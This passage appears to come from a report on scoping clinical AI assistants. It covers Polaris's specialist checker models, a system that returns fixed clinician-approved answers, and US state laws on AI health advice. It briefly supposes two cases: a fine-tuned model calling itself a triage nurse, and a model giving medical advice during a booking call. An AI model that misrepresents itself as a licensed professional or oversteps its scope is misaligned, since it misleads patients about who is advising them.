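g-AMIE's guardrail is one way to hold a limit without relying on the model that talks to the patient. Hippocratic AI, an American company, divides the work further in a system for telephone calls. Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Polaris*, describe a main model that leads the conversation and a group of specialist models that support and check it. One compares the doses that patients report with their prescriptions, another looks up laboratory results in their records, and another decides when to bring in a human. A checklist model tracks which parts of the call remain, which addresses omissions as well as errors.

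Polaris was trained in a way close to how a clinic might tune a model. The company trained the main model partly on conversations between experienced nurses and actors playing patients, and nurses then reviewed its replies and rewrote poor ones. The model learned how nurses talk, while the facts about a patient were supposed to come from the record through the specialists. In principle, this avoids much of the missing-chart problem. Polaris also does less than AMIE. It handles tasks such as checking on medicines and explaining how to prepare for a procedure, but not diagnosis.

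Speed matters more on the telephone than in a typed chat, so the main model does not wait for every specialist, and some findings arrive only in time for a later turn. If a late finding reveals a mistake, the caller may already have heard it, and the system can only correct itself. g-AMIE's guardrail checks every reply before it is sent, but a caller would hear that delay as silence. A clinic could make the model wait when the subject is medicines and let it answer questions about parking at once.

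More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians tested Polaris by posing as patients, and rated it on a par with human nurses overall for medical safety, bedside manner and other qualities. The company ran this evaluation itself, and the testers were not ill. Ratings of whole conversations are also a poor measure of how often a system breaks a particular limit. A clinic would need to know how often the system answers questions on the clinic's own forbidden list.

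### Fixed answers written by clinicians

A stricter method is to stop the model from writing clinical answers at all. Sato, Matsushita and colleagues (2025), in *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*, built such a system for patients in Japan awaiting a tooth extraction or gastroscopy. A small model compares the patient's question with a list of known questions, about 4,000 for tooth extraction and 1,600 for gastroscopy. If one is similar enough, the system returns its clinician-approved answer word for word. Otherwise, it treats the message as small talk, and a language model writes a friendly reply.

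The researchers tested the sorting on 400 invented messages, half of them clinical, and found seven mistakes. The system classed four small-talk messages as clinical, which would merely puzzle the patient. It also classed three clinical questions as small talk, including one that asked what to do about numbness in the tongue or lips. That question would have gone to the only part of the system that writes its own replies. A clinic could reverse the default, so that anything the system doesn't recognise goes to a nurse.

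The test was also easier than real use. Language models wrote the messages in standard Japanese, without the slips and half-sentences of real patients. The test measured whether the system recognised a question as clinical, which is easier than choosing the right answer, and a well-written answer to a different question could still mislead a patient.

The gastroscopy list has a category for medicines on the day of the procedure, including blood thinners. A fixed answer solves the problem of authority, since a clinician approved it, but it is still given without checking the caller's chart. Everyone who asks gets the same words, so the answer has to be safe for all 100 callers in the earlier example. That rules out "Two days" but allows "Don't stop it until a nurse has checked your record; I'll ask one to call you".

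Fixed answers also don't prevent omissions, because the system answers what the patient asks and doesn't look for what the patient hasn't mentioned. A clinic could add fixed warning questions for certain subjects, so that the system asks about bleeding whenever a patient mentions a blood thinner.

### US rules on advice and implied licences

In the United States, state laws generally reserve diagnosis and treatment for people licensed to practise medicine or nursing, and a language model can't hold a licence. When a model gives individual advice, the clinic has to be able to show which licensed person was responsible, which is difficult if nobody authorised the answer.

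California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, goes further. It bans AI systems from implying, in their advertising or in what they say to users, that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. A model tuned on call recordings could break this rule by copying a routine greeting such as "This is the triage nurse, how can I help?" Removing names from the transcripts would leave the job title in place. The clinic should delete or rewrite such greetings before training, and check that the tuned model doesn't call itself a nurse when a caller asks.

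Another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, applies when a clinic uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. On the telephone, the system must say at the start and end of the call that it is AI, and the clinic must tell patients how to reach a human. Scheduling and billing are exempt. So if a clinic leaves the notice off its booking calls and the model starts giving medical advice during one, the overreach also puts the clinic in breach of the law. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt too, but a live call leaves no time for review.

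Under California's Assembly Bill 316, also in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A clinic that fine-tunes a model has arguably modified it as well as used it. The clinic can still raise other defences, including that it took reasonable care, and a written scope with test results would help to show this.

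For helplines, the rules on mental health are often stricter. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Vermont requires a professional to check AI-written mental health advice first. The same tuned model could therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another. A helpline that takes calls from several states would have to limit the model to what the strictest state allows, or find out where each caller is before the model generates any therapeutic content.
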